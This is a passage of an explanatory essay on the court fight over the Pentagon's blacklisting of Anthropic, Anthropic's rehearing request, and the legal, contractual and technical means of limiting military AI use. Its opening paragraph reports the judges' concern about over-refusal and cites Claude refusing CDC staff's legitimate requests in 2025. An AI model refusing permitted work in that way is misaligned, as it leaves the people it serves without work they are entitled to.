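Katsas was more worried about refusals. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he found it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. He noted that Claude had refused government users more than once. The example the government cited most in California involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The example shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate work,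 but it is weak evidence about the two disputed limits, which Anthropic had put in the contract and could not enforce by technical means.

At the hearing in May, Katsas said a model might be "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AI safety researchers say the same, and Anthropic had used the point to argue against letting Claude choose whom to kill. The judges instead treated it as a reason to defer to the officials who wanted no such restriction, adopting the safety claim without the caution Anthropic had drawn from it.

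### The request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defence work. It does not bar other agencies from using Claude, and Lin struck down both Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. The company had told her that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The D.C. Circuit majority was less worried about the harm, noting that investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion.

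On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires, that the ruling conflicted with the court's due process precedents, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

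The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief opposing a rehearing. It cited Anthropic's statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*), using the company's warnings as an argument for excluding it.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the ruling, whose reasoning applies to most software suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

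### Who should set the limits

Supporters of the Pentagon say that a company may refuse to sell to it, but should not sell it an essential tool and then keep control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, calls the result "operational uncertainty". Michael, for example, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A ship's crew under missile attack could not do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but if the company did offer exceptions by telephone, that would explain why Michael feared such a role. A clearer clause, such as one that excluded missile defence from "lethal autonomous warfare", might have met his concern without giving up the limit.

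WFMD also quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits on these two uses would have barely restricted the Pentagon, and the dispute was over who decides what counts as surveillance or as human involvement. The Pentagon had a strong case for leaving such decisions to elected officials and the law. Anthropic also had a strong case that surveillance law lagged behind the technology and that a manufacturer is entitled to say what its product cannot safely do.

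The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier without calling the company a security risk, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Hegseth's designations instead extended "supply chain risk", a term for hostile interference, to a supplier that openly refused a contract clause.

### What makes a limit hold

| Tool | What makes it hold | How long it held | What weakened it |
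|---|---|---|---|
| Personal refusal | Conscience and reputation | Wiener: from 1947 to his death in 1964 | Other people did the work |
| Staff pressure | A company's need for employees who are hard to replace | Google's weapons pledge: June 2018 to February 2025 | Competition for defence contracts, and dismissals |
| Usage policy | Customers' fear of losing access | OpenAI's ban on military uses: until January 2024 | The company rewrote it |
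| Contract | The other side's signature, and the courts | Anthropic's two limits: about two years | The customer demanded new terms |
| Technical restriction | The model refuses | Still common in commercial models | Developers loosen it for military customers, and one court counts it as manipulation |
| Law | Courts and penalties, for every supplier | Depends on the legislature | Exceptions, secrecy and repeal |

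Reputation and staff pressure are most effective at limiting military use when the person or company is hard to replace. Few firms could have done Google's work on Maven in 2018, yet the Pentagon still found substitutes, and by 2026 it had several suppliers of frontier models. Employees have also begun to act across companies, as when staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. If they could persuade their own employers to insist on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would find it harder to avoid those limits by switching suppliers.

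If a contract forbids a use, the model can still carry it out, and the supplier may never find out. Training the model to refuse works even without monitoring, but it can also block legitimate tasks, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it gives the government grounds to exclude the supplier. A developer that wants to keep government customers now has a reason to put its limits in the contract, even though they are easier to ignore there.

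Even a complete win in court would protect only Anthropic's freedom to refuse. MeriTalk notes that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, so the Pentagon could still use Grok for whatever Claude's terms forbid. Only a law could apply the same limit to every model, including any the armed forces build themselves.

Congress has considered both protecting companies that refuse contract terms and limiting how the military uses AI. A defence bill in July 2026 contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post by a spectator at one of Lin's hearings. That language would not limit what the Pentagon does. The Senate bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law addresses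 use but keeps the Pentagon's flexible wording. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, comes closest to Anthropic's limits. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Judges could enforce such a ban only if somebody told them of a violation, and most people in a position to know would hold security clearances.
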